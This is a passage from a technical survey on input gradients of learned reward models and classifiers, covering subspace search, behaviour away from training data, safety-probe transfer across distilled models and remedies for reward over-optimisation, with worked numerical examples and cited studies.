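Choromanski and colleagues report that ASEBO needed fewer evaluations than other methods, mostly when tuning the parameters of controllers for simulated robots. The reduction in dimension can be modest. For two controllers with 212 parameters, they found that 100 dimensions held 99.5 per cent of the variance of the estimated gradients.

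### How much of the gradient a subspace captures

Confining a search to fewer directions doesn't by itself make its steps more effective. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this with a short calculation in *RiDEx*. Let g be the gradient at some point and u a random unit vector in D dimensions. By symmetry, the average of uuᵀ is a multiple of the identity, and its diagonal entries add up to 1, so the multiple is 1/D. The mean squared slope along u is therefore ‖g‖²/D.

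If u is instead drawn at random from a k-dimensional subspace that captures a share ρ of ‖g‖², the same argument gives a mean squared slope of ρ‖g‖²/k, which is ρD/k times the earlier value. A random subspace captures k/D of ‖g‖² on average, so this factor averages 1. The restriction helps only if ρ exceeds k/D. In the running example, the blend captures 5/6 of the mean squared gradient, compared with an average of 1/3 for a random direction, so the factor is 2.5.

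REMBO's theorem is consistent with this because it allows steps of any length. For a linear score and a fixed step length, the best step within a random k-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space raises the score by only about √(k/D) times as much as the best unrestricted step. For ten directions out of 4,096, that is about 5 per cent.

Yan and colleagues tested the idea on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that turns noise into an image over several steps. At each step, a network predicts how the partly formed image should change. RiDEx makes two versions of one of these predictions, one with a small perturbation added and one with it subtracted, and the generator finishes an image from each. RiDEx then uses the difference between the two images' rewards to train the generator. This avoids the problem of mapping back, because every perturbation produces an actual image.

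The comparison of directions used 256 partly generated images for each of two reward models, HPSv2 and PickScore, which predict which images people prefer. All perturbations were the same size, and the table gives half the average difference in reward between perturbing an image along a direction and perturbing it the opposite way. The prompt-based direction is the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt.

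| Direction | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the same reward | 1.5624 | 0.3916 |
| Prompt-based | 0.0674 | 0.0215 |
| Random | 0.0023 | 0.0010 |

Turning the gradient direction by 90 degrees while keeping the perturbation the same size cut the gain in HPSv2 from 1.625 to 0.005. Each of the two rewards also responded more to its own gradient than to the other's, so a subspace that suits one reward model may not suit another.

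Directions that visibly change an image do not necessarily raise its reward. Yan and colleagues split each reward gradient into a part along directions that strongly affect the features of a general image-recognition network, and a remainder. When both were scaled to the same size, the first part recovered less than 40 per cent of the gain and the remainder more than 95 per cent. The feature directions also varied between partly generated images, so directions estimated for one image predicted the response of another poorly, with a cosine between 0.05 and 0.12. Re-estimating the directions raised the cosine to between 0.64 and 0.82.

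When trained with reward gradients, RiDEx took 7.6 GPU hours to match the best HPSv2 score of an earlier method, DiffusionNFT, which had taken 114.6 GPU hours. For PickScore, RiDEx took 7.7 GPU hours and DiffusionNFT took 222.5. On two rewards without usable gradients, where RiDEx relied on the prompt-based direction, it was only 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast as DiffusionNFT.

Some of the larger speed-up probably comes from using reward gradients, which DiffusionNFT does not use. ReFL, which also trains on them, reached a PickScore of 23.92, close to RiDEx's 24.08, but its HPSv2 score was clearly lower (35.8 against 38.5). These results measure the same rewards that training optimised, so over-optimisation may account for part of the gains.

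### What restriction does to a wrong reward

In the running example, whether restricting the search to the blend lowers the best score depends on R, the maximum distance the search can move from the average response. The best score along the blend alone is √5·R. At R = 2 this is 4.47, which is also the best score in the full space. At R = 4 it is 8.94, but the full search reaches 5 + 5.5 = 10.5. The full search stops at t = √5 along the blend and uses the rest of the distance to move 3.3 standard deviations along tone, in either direction.

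If the learned score is correct, restricting the search lowers the reward by 1.56 points. But suppose people don't care about tone and the term 0.5x₃² is a fitting error, so the true reward is 2x₁ + x₂. The input found by the full search then has a true reward of 5, while the one found by the restricted search has 8.94.

The error could equally lie along the retained direction. Suppose the learned score is right about tone, but people tire of long answers packed with relevant detail. Up to t = 2, the true reward rises with t as the model predicts, but it then falls just as steeply, so the blend's true contribution is back to zero at t = 4. Only 2.3 per cent of ordinary responses lie beyond t = 2, so the preference data could easily contain too few examples to show the decline.

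| Search | Learned score | True reward if the tone term is an error | True reward if the blend turns down after t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either search, R = 2 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Blend only, R = 4 | 8.94 | 8.94 | 0 |
| Full space, R = 4 | 10.5 | 5 | 9.44 |

A search restricted to a few directions can still move far from the data. With R = 4, the blend-only search ends four standard deviations from the average, at a value of t that fewer than one ordinary response in 30,000 exceeds. Keeping the search near the data requires other methods, such as conservative reward models or guidance towards the data subspace.

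The gradient matrix C also doesn't separate a reward model's errors from what it has learned correctly, because the model's gradients contain both. For example, suppose the learned score is linear and the true reward is 2x₁ + x₂, so the other 4,094 coordinates have no effect. The learned weights differ from the true ones by independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Together, these errors form a vector of length 6.4, nearly three times as long as the true weight vector. C has one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points along the learned weights, errors included. Restricting the search to that direction therefore leads to the same input as the full search. At R = 4, the learned score there is about 27 and the true reward is about 3, although a true reward of 8.94 was possible.

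## How gradients behave away from the training data

An input gradient describes how a score changes near one input, so the gradient matrix C describes the score only in the region that the reference distribution covers. Inputs can leave that region when familiar features take unusual values, as when responses become longer or warmer than before. They can also leave it by moving in directions along which the training data never varied, where no example shows how the score should change.

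### When the distribution shifts

In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃², the gradient is (2, 1, x₃). Suppose responses become much warmer, so that tone has a mean of 4 instead of 0 and still has a standard deviation of 1. The mean of x₃² is then 4² + 1 = 17, and

C = rows (4, 2, 8), (2, 1, 4), (8, 4, 17).

The eigenvalues change from 5, 1 and 0 to about 21.8, 0.23 and 0. The top direction was a blend of relevance and length. It is now (0.42, 0.21, 0.88), which is 62 degrees away. The score function is the same, but C changes because tone's slope, which used to average zero, is now about 4 for a typical response.

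How much this matters depends on how many directions the analyst kept. The score still depends only on the blend and tone, so a summary with both directions has the right coordinates. A summary that keeps only the blend accounted for 91 per cent of the variance before the shift but accounts for 23 per cent after it. A reduced model fitted before the shift does even worse, because it adds 0.5 for tone when tone now contributes 8.5 on average. Its mean squared error is 80.5, nearly four times the variance of the score. Yet the new top direction alone accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance, so the score looks closer to one-dimensional after the shift than before it.

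Other explanations of a model have the same dependence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every method of assigning credit to features relies on assumptions, such as which reference to compare an input with.

### Testing for a shift

An analyst with gradients from the old distribution can sometimes estimate the new C without running the model again. If p is the old density of the inputs and q is the new one, each sample gets the weight w = q(x)/p(x), and the estimate is

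Ĉ = Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

When the mean of a standard normal tone x₃ shifts to μ, each sample gets the weight w = exp(μx₃ − μ²/2), so warm responses count for more. This weighting reduces the effective sample size. By a common rule of thumb, N weighted samples are equivalent to about N/E[w²] samples drawn from the shifted distribution, or N·exp(−μ²) here.

| New mean of tone | Eigenvalues of C | Turn of the top direction | Effective share of the old sample |
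|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 1, 0 | 0° | 100% |
| 1 | 6.19, 0.81, 0 | 28° | 37% |
| 2 | 9.47, 0.53, 0 | 45° | 1.8% |
| 4 | 21.8, 0.23, 0 | 62° | about 1 in 9 million |

Reweighting works for a shift of one standard deviation but not four, because no weighting can raise the average tone above the highest value in the sample, which is typically about 3.2 for 1,000 old responses.

The analyst may not know in advance how the distribution will change. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, search for the change that most affects Sobol' total indices, which measure variance instead of slopes. They divide the input space into boxes and raise or lower the density in each box, choosing the sign that has the largest effect on the index. They then recompute the index as a weighted average of scores they already have. The same idea would carry over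 to C, since its entries are also averages. In the running example, one change of the size they allow would double the weight of every warm response and drop every cold one, which turns the top direction by 21 degrees.

Their method assumes a bounded input space in which the original density is positive everywhere, and it changes the density by at most its own value before rescaling. Neither this method nor any other form of reweighting can put weight on inputs that the old distribution never produces, because the ratio q/p has no finite value where p is zero. Suppose the score also contains the term 3·max(x₄ − 3, 0), where x₄ is standard normal. About one response in 740 has x₄ above 3, so a sample of 1,000 has a 26 per cent chance of containing none, in which case every sampled gradient is zero along x₄. If the mean of x₄ then moves to 4, the mean squared slope along x₄ is about 7.6, larger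 than any eigenvalue the analyst had seen.

The densities of hidden states are also unknown. An analyst with examples of both kinds of text could train a classifier to tell them apart and turn its probabilities into weights, but anyone who has the new texts can compute their gradients directly, without human labels. If a language model has been training against the reward model, its current responses are the natural sample to use. The sine of the angle between the old and new top directions, here 0.88, measures how far C has moved, and a bootstrap on each sample indicates how much of the difference is noise.

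### Directions the data never used

In a direction along which the training data never varied, the gradient can be left over from the network's random starting weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove this for a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0),

where each of the H hidden units has a vector of incoming weights wᵢ and one outgoing weight uᵢ.

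By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to wᵢ is a number times the input x, or zero if the unit is inactive. Every training step therefore adds multiples of training inputs to wᵢ. If all training inputs lie in a data subspace, so do the steps. The part of wᵢ outside the subspace, ŵᵢ, therefore keeps its initial random value throughout training.

At an input x in the data subspace, the input gradient is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units, so its part outside the subspace is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ. Standard initialisation draws the coordinates of wᵢ from a normal distribution with variance 1/D, where D is the number of input coordinates, and Melamed and colleagues set each uᵢ to 1/√H or −1/√H at random. If q dimensions lie outside the data subspace, the squared length of one term averages q/(HD). The terms are independent and have mean zero, so their expected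 squared lengths add up. Which units are active depends only on the weights inside the subspace, so selecting them doesn't bias the sum. If a share α of the units is active, the part of the gradient outside the subspace has a length of about

√(αq/D).

The theorem gives a lower bound of √(αq/(2D)), which holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−q/16).

For example, suppose D = 4,096, the data span 1,024 dimensions and half of the units are active. Then q/D is 0.75 and the length is about 0.61, with a guaranteed minimum of 0.43. An input with coordinates of size 1 has length 64, and by a linear estimate, a step of length 8 outside the data subspace would change the score by about 5 points. The labels have almost no effect on this, because they can affect which units are active but shuffling them would not change the leftover weights.

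### What the theorem assumes

The argument requires that the data lie exactly in a linear subspace and that training use gradient descent or its stochastic version, with no penalty on the weights. It also assumes that only the first layer is trained. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps can leave the span of the data and change the leftover weights.

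A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that a longer step will keep changing the score at the same rate. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that a perturbation outside the data subspace can reverse the sign of the score. The same perturbation works for every input in the subspace, except that its length and sign may change. The proof requires q ≥ 32(H − 1) log(H²D), which severely limits the network's width. With D = 4,096 and q = 3,072, it allows at most eight hidden units. Its bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. If a quarter of the units are active and push the score in the required direction, the bound is about 52 times the score, so for a score of 1 the perturbation could be almost as long as the input. The gradient result has no such limit on width and is more informative here.

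Real data are also only approximately low-dimensional. Melamed and colleagues find that 216 principal components account for 95 per cent of the variance of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 coordinates. The other 5 per cent lies along the remaining directions, so training still changes the weights there, but slowly. In a linear model with squared loss, each step of size η multiplies the distance between the current weight and the best one by 1 − ηs² along a principal component with variance s². After 10,000 steps with η = 0.1, the initial error is effectively gone along a component with standard deviation 1, but 90 per cent of it remains along one with standard deviation 0.01.

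When a linear reward head is trained on fixed hidden states, the part of its weight vector that the comparisons don't determine also keeps its initial value. The hidden layers start from a pretrained language model instead of random numbers, so any part of their initial weights that remains after reward training comes from pretraining, and the formula for its size doesn't apply.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

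The size of the leftover gradient is about β√(αq), where β is the standard deviation of the starting weights, so halving β halves the gradient. For β = 1/(D√2), Melamed and colleagues prove an upper bound of 1/√D, which is 0.016 for D = 4,096 coordinates.

Weight decay works more gradually. Each step with learning rate η and penalty λ multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, and nothing in the data pushes them back up, so after T steps they have shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. Reaching the same bound of 0.016 from a standard start takes about 4.5/(ηλ) steps. A short fine-tuning run can end long before then. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a penalty of 0.1 and 5,000 steps, the leftover weights keep 99.5 per cent of their original size.

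Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network, a setting their proofs do not cover, with progressively smaller starting weights in the first layer. They used random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and images of handwritten digits projected onto 32 principal components. At each of 200 points, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's decision. Smaller starting weights increased the perturbation needed outside the data subspace but had almost no effect on the perturbation needed within it. This matches the derivation, since training can correct the weights inside the subspace but does not change those outside it.

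### Why such directions can top the gradient matrix

C averages squared slopes without checking whether the inputs vary along them. Suppose x₁ has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, x₂ is always 0 in the data, and

f = 0.2x₁ + 0.06x₁x₂.

On the data, the score is 0.2x₁, with a standard deviation of 2. The gradient there is (0.2, 0.06x₁), so the mean squared slope is 0.04 along x₁ and 0.36 along x₂, and the product of the two slopes averages zero. C therefore ranks x₂ above x₁ by nine to one. But dropping x₂ causes no error on the data, where the score depends only on x₁, and a summary that keeps only x₂ explains none of the score's variance.

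The same thing can happen in the two-layer network. If each hidden unit is active on half of the inputs, independently of the others, the part of C outside the data subspace has a largest eigenvalue of about q/(4D), or 0.19 in the example above. By comparison, a score that varies by 2 points along a direction in which the data vary by 10 gives only 0.04. The eigenvector for the larger value is Σᵢ uᵢŵᵢ, summed over all units, which lies along the same line as the perturbation that reverses every input's score. The top direction of C would then reflect the random starting weights.

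Weighting C by the covariance of the inputs removes these directions, because the covariance is zero along them. That is right for summarising the score on ordinary inputs. But the model's score still changes steeply along these directions, and a search that can reach such inputs will exploit the slope.

### Far out along a ray

Far from the data, the gradient of a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) stops changing along any fixed direction. Along a ray x = tv, where v is fixed and t grows, the input to each first-layer unit changes linearly with t, so it changes sign at most once. After the last sign change, the first layer's outputs also change linearly with t, so the same argument applies to the next layer. Repeating the argument through every layer shows that the score eventually changes linearly with t.

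This argument doesn't establish how far out "eventually" is. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for two-layer networks with squared loss, the slope along a ray approaches its final value with an error that shrinks like 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as inputs left the training range. A straight line fitted to the predictions there always explained more than 99 per cent of their variation.

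In the running example, a ReLU network that learned the tone term from responses with tones between −3 and 3 would not continue the curve above 3, and its slope along tone would stay near 3. On responses in that higher range, nearly every gradient would be close to (2, 1, 3), and C would have one large eigenvalue of about 14, with a top direction 53 degrees from the blend. The score would look almost perfectly one-dimensional, but its single direction would result from where the training data stopped.

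The final slope is correct only if the true function is also linear there. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their two-layer network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Errors outside the training range were much larger when they held one input coordinate constant during training or restricted some coordinates to one sign. A constant coordinate is a simple case of a direction in which the training data do not vary.

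How a network behaves away from its training data depends partly on its activation function. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 64 hidden units to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. With sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends, the predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU units, which are common in language models and resemble a smooth ReLU, the predictions followed straight lines on both sides. At x = 200 the GELU network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Each GELU unit is flat on one side, but a network normally contains units that face both ways, so its output keeps changing in both directions. In a wider test of GELU networks, 14 of 15 diverged in both directions.

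Language models normalise their activations, which none of these networks did. Rocha and colleagues cite a study by Kang and colleagues in which networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant prediction as the inputs became less familiar. A Llama-type network rescales the hidden state to a standard size before each block of computation and again before the final linear layer. If an analyst multiplies a middle-layer hidden state by a large factor t, the later blocks receive the same rescaled vector as before, so the amounts they add stay roughly constant while the original vector grows. The score therefore approaches the one that the linear layer would give to the rescaled original vector alone, and the gradient shrinks like 1/t. In such a model, very distant hidden states contribute little to C, and an analyst cannot tell from a small gradient there whether the score is right.

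### Gradients that lie along the data

Data may lie near a curved surface, or manifold, instead of a flat subspace. Close to any one point, the manifold looks like a subspace, called the tangent space. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect the direction of the gradient at that point to the model's robustness. Let P be the projection onto the tangent space, and let u be random normal noise with the same small standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f·u, whose mean square is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise acts only outside the tangent space, the mean square is σ²‖(I − P)∇f‖². The ratio of the two is

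‖(I − P)∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

which is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the tangent space. A model is therefore insensitive to small off-manifold noise, relative to its overall sensitivity, exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. In the example with f = 0.2x₁ + 0.06x₁x₂, the gradient at x₁ = 10 is (0.2, 0.6), so 90 per cent of the squared length lies outside the data subspace.

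The equivalence follows almost directly from the definitions and holds only as the noise goes to zero. Its practical interest comes from experiments on image classifiers. Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with varying amounts of robustness training, such as a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient, and estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder. With little or no robustness training, the classifiers were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As the penalty grew, off-manifold sensitivity fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. With a still larger penalty, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

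The paper explains the order by splitting the penalty into two parts. Reducing slopes along the manifold makes the classes harder to tell apart, whereas reducing slopes outside it doesn't make the training data harder to classify. The paper offers this as an argument, not a proof, and its experiments cover only images. For a reward model, the argument suggests using a moderate gradient penalty, chosen by monitoring accuracy on held-out comparisons.

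*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) examined whether gradients along the manifold also make better explanations. It scored each gradient by dividing the length of its projection onto the tangent space by its full length. A random vector in D dimensions scores about √(k/D) when the tangent space has k dimensions. This is about 0.1 for the paper's generated digits, where k is 10 and D is 1,024. Gradients of ordinary classifiers scored above the random level on all six image datasets. Three common explanation methods that average gradients or multiply them by the input scored higher still. The score is a ratio of lengths, so a score of 0.5 means that 75 per cent of the gradient's squared length lies outside the tangent space.

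In a user study, participants judged the parts of explanations inside the tangent space to be more structured than the parts outside it. This structure makes them easier to read but not more faithful to the model. If the score changes when an input leaves the manifold, deleting the part of the gradient outside the tangent space hides a real property of the model. Bordt and colleagues also found that good accuracy on new images did not ensure alignment with the tangent space. Under standard training, alignment got worse as the network fitted the labels more closely. Training on adversarial examples improved it on every dataset.

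### Finding leftover gradients in text classifiers

The manifold is harder to estimate for text. In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), Melamed and Caruana try to detect leftover gradients, which lie outside the data subspace, without estimating the manifold. If these gradients come from the random starting weights, they should differ between two networks trained from different starting weights. For the two-layer network, Melamed and Caruana prove that the cosine between the two leftover gradients is of order 1/√q, where q is the number of unused dimensions. For 26,000 unused dimensions, this is about 0.006.

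They apply this to a film-review classifier that represents each review as 500 words with 64 coordinates each, or 32,000 numbers. About 6,000 principal components account for practically all the variance. They train several more networks on the same data from different starting weights, then compare each word's gradient with the gradients for the same word in the other networks. They discard words with unusually long gradients and keep the ten with the highest average cosine similarity.

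For one negative review, the words with the longest gradients were neutral, while the new method picked out phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". In a malicious PowerShell script, it picked out the commands that download, decode and run hidden code, whereas the longest gradients were on routine network settings. These examples are persuasive, but the paper relies on them instead of measuring how often the method succeeds. The test is also weaker for single words than the theorem suggests, because two random vectors in 64 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.1.

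The method would need changes before anyone could use it on reward models. Developers usually start several reward models from one pretrained language model, so any hidden-layer weights left over from that model would be the same in all of them. The reward models' gradients could then agree closely in directions that the preference data doesn't cover. Starting from different pretrained models avoids this, but then the analyst can't compare the gradients by cosine similarity.

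### Safety probes on new models and new prompts

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows which parts of a learned direction survive a change of model or prompts. Tsatsos trained a linear safety probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled model. DeepSeek made the distilled model by training the base model on the written reasoning of a stronger one.

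The training set, XSTest, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. A second set, OR-Bench, supplied harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. Tsatsos measured ranking accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. He also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned between a base model and its successor.

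| Base model | Turn in the distilled model | XSTest AUC, base and distilled | OR-Bench AUC, base and distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878, 0.875 | 0.747, 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908, 0.897 | 0.669, 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899, 0.903 | 0.702, 0.713 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931, 0.942 | 0.840, 0.825 |

In the instruction-tuned models, the direction turned by 17 to 34 degrees. Across both kinds of successor, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUC. Under distillation, most of the 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety turned about as much as the safety direction did.

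If safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clouds, a probe at an angle θ to the line between their centres keeps a share cos θ of the gap, while the spread stays the same. A turn of 35 degrees therefore removes only about 18 per cent of the separation. For the distilled Llama model, a probe trained on that model has an AUC of 0.930. The predicted AUC for the old probe is 0.886, and the measured value is 0.897. In all four distilled models, the old probe kept more of the separation than the angle predicts (88 to 98 per cent, against 82 to 86). A plausible reason is that part of the turn is perpendicular to the probe's own weights, or lies in directions along which the prompts hardly vary.

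Thresholds carried over much less well than rankings. At the threshold that catches 90 per cent of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the base models' probes caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, because these scored lower. At the default threshold, an estimated probability of harm of one half, the probes caught 59 to 81 per cent. But they also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, so a change of model can also shift the scores relative to the threshold. The probes in the multilingual study by Aziz, Hanif and Koto had a similar problem.

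The probes partly respond to how harmful a prompt sounds. They beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. The training set has only 450 prompts. The OR-Bench labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process, so some apparent false alarms may be labelling errors.

A linear probe's raw score has the same gradient everywhere, so C is identical on XSTest and OR-Bench, and recomputing it on the new prompts would not have revealed the threshold problem. The two sets of prompts differ in where they lie along the gradient direction. An analyst has to compare the score distributions to detect this shift, then recalibrate the threshold on labelled prompts from the new source.

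## Keeping the optimised reward close to the true one

Over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising after true quality has stopped, can result simply from selecting among ordinary responses. The reward model in the earlier example adds 10 points for a phrase found in one response in 10,000. Suppose that it otherwise measures true quality perfectly and that quality is standard normal. If a program draws 100 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, that response's true quality averages 2.5. The average rises to 2.9 with 1,000 draws but falls to 1.6 with 10,000, because the response kept then contains the phrase 63 per cent of the time.

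Following the gradient finds errors faster than random draws do. Let f* be the true reward, f the learned score and e = f − f* the error. A small uphill step η∇f changes the error by

η∇e·∇f = η(‖∇e‖² + ∇e·∇f*).

The first term is never negative, so the overestimate grows unless the error's gradient points mostly against the true gradient. When there are many dimensions, the first term can dominate. In the earlier example of a linear score whose 4,096 learned weights are each off by about 0.1, ‖∇e‖² is about 41 and ‖∇f*‖² is 5, so error accounts for roughly 41 of every 46 points of predicted gain.

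A two-variable example is useful for comparing remedies. Let u have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, and let v always be 0 there. People like u and dislike any departure from v = 0, while the reward model has a leftover slope along v:

f* = u − v², f = u + 0.5v.

The two functions agree on all the training data. Starting from (0, 0), gradient ascent with a total step size s (the number of steps times the size of each) reaches (s, 0.5s). The learned score there is 1.25s and the true reward is s − 0.25s². The true reward peaks at 1 when s = 2 and falls back to 0 at s = 4, where the learned score is 5.

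### Training the model to be cautious

One remedy is to run the search during training and lower the model's score wherever the search ends up. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues developed this method in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) for offline optimisation, where a designer has a fixed set of past experiments and can't run new ones. Optimising a reward model without collecting further judgements is the same kind of problem.

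1. Take an input x₀ from the training set, with its measured value y.
2. Run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model from x₀, and call the result x_T.
3. Update the model's weights to reduce the loss ½(f(x₀) − y)² + α[f(x_T) − f(x₀)], averaged over training inputs.
4. Repeat until training ends.
5. Start from the best input in the training set, run the same number of ascent steps on the finished model and return the result.

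The term −αf(x₀) is included because lowering scores only at x_T could also lower the scores of ordinary inputs. The search in step 5 uses the same number of steps as the searches during training, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the model's scores. But the training searches start from all over the dataset, with few near its best input, so training may have lowered scores least where the final search goes.

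The effect on the scores is easy to work out for a model flexible enough to set each one separately. Let p(x) be the share of training inputs at x and μ(x) the share of ascent runs that end there. If μ stays fixed, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

f(x) = y + α(1 − μ(x)/p(x)).

With α = 0.5, an input's score falls by one point if ascent runs end there three times as often as training inputs occur there. The score rises by half a point if no runs end there, so the model is not pessimistic everywhere. Trabucco and colleagues claim a lower bound on the true value only for inputs that the search encounters, and under several assumptions. Where p is zero and μ is not, the formula has no finite value, and only the smoothness of the network and the size of α limit how far the score falls.

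A short ascent of total step size s raises the score by about s‖∇f(x₀)‖², so the extra loss, averaged over the training set, is about αs times the sum of the eigenvalues of the gradient matrix C. This loss shrinks the model's slope along directions it needs to fit the data and removes the slope along the others. In the example, if the model is linear and each update treats x_T as fixed, the slope along v goes to 0 and the slope along u goes to 1/(1 + αs). With α = 0.5 and s = 4, the search ends at u = 1.33 and v = 0, where the true reward is 1.33 and the learned score is 0.44. The ordinary model's search ended with a true reward of 0 and a learned score of 5.

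Choosing α is difficult without new experiments, since its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Trabucco and colleagues instead set a limit τ on the average improvement that the model predicts from a search, f(x_T) − f(x₀), and let training adjust α to meet it. After putting the measured values on a common scale, they used τ = 0.5 for all continuous tasks and 2.0 for all discrete ones. Their method was best on four of seven design tasks, which included protein sequences, robot shapes and superconducting materials, and beat the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall. None of the tasks used a language-model reward model.

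### A penalty on a different gradient

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, object that Conservative Objective Models lower scores only in the small region that the ascent runs reach. Their method, IGNITE, limits how much the model's average prediction can change when its weights change slightly. If h(θ) is the average prediction over the dataset for weights θ, a change in the weights of length at most ρ can alter h by up to about ρ‖∇h(θ)‖, and training keeps this quantity below a threshold. They reason that if some small change in the weights would turn the model into the true function, and no small change alters the predictions much, the model must already be close to the true function. They added the penalty to existing offline optimisers and report gains of up to 9.6 per cent.

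The penalty applies to the gradient with respect to the weights, so it doesn't necessarily flatten the score along any input direction. For a linear reward head w·h + b on fixed hidden states, the gradient of the average prediction with respect to (w, b) is the average hidden state followed by a 1. This gradient doesn't depend on w, so the penalty would leave the head unchanged. The penalty can affect a reward model only through the layers below the head. A developer who wants to reduce leftover slopes, such as the one along v, needs a penalty on the input gradient.

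### When a fixed dataset is enough

Good average accuracy does not ensure that optimisation from a fixed dataset will work, even with the best possible algorithm. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects three proofs of this by Balkanski, Singer and others. One concerns maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. An algorithm that can look up the coverage of any choice can reach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the optimum by repeatedly adding the set that contributes the most new items. Coverage functions are also learnable, meaning that a reasonable number of examples is enough to predict nearly all values closely. Yet from examples alone, no algorithm can guarantee more than a share of the optimum that shrinks roughly like 2^(−√n), where n is the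 size of the problem.

Another proof covers convex functions with values between 0 and 1, which are normally easy to minimise. It shows that no algorithm using a reasonable number of samples can guarantee a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum. In each proof, the location of the optimum depends on a detail that hardly affects typical values, so the samples almost never reveal it.

Qian and colleagues prove that in some cases it is enough for the learned function to be accurate at the points the optimiser visits. For gradient descent on convex functions, it is enough for its gradients to be accurate at those points. Their method learns from artificial search paths built from the dataset, and had an average rank of 3.1 among 25 methods on five design tasks.

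With a reward model, the search path depends on the learned score, so nobody knows in advance which responses need accurate scores. The result is more useful as advice on where to collect new labels. Human comparisons between responses from successive stages of optimisation test accuracy along that path much better than the same number of extra comparisons from the original distribution.

### Splitting the reward at the edge of the data

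Suppose the training inputs lie in a data subspace, and write each input as x = x∥ + x⊥, where x∥ is its projection onto the subspace and x⊥ is the remainder. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, assume that the true reward splits in the same way:

f*(x) = g(x∥) + h(x⊥).

The data contain information about g but none about h. The journal version, *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), assumes that h is zero in the subspace and negative outside it. This is reasonable for proteins, because a sequence unlike any natural one probably won't fold. In the two-variable example, g is u and h is −v².

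Both papers generate inputs with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from examples and can then turn pure noise into new examples step by step. They fit a reward model to a small labelled set, use it to score a large unlabelled set, and train the diffusion model to produce inputs with a requested score a. The shortfall, which is a minus the average true reward of the generated inputs, is at most the sum of three errors:

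- the reward model's error on inputs with the requested score;
- the diffusion model's error within the subspace;
- the average penalty −h(x⊥) for leaving the subspace. (Both papers print this term with a plus sign, which would make a penalty reduce the shortfall.)

All three errors can grow with a. For a linear reward and normally distributed data in a subspace of dimension d, the bound on the second error grows in proportion to a when a is below d, and to a² when a is above d. The bound on the distance from the subspace also increases with a. Li and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a reward model fitted to pairwise preferences under the Bradley–Terry model.

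Yuan and colleagues ran a simulation with a 16-dimensional subspace in 64 dimensions. For low targets, the average true reward rose almost in step with the target. As they raised the target further, the true reward began to fall, the generated inputs moved away from the subspace, and their distribution moved away from that of the training data.

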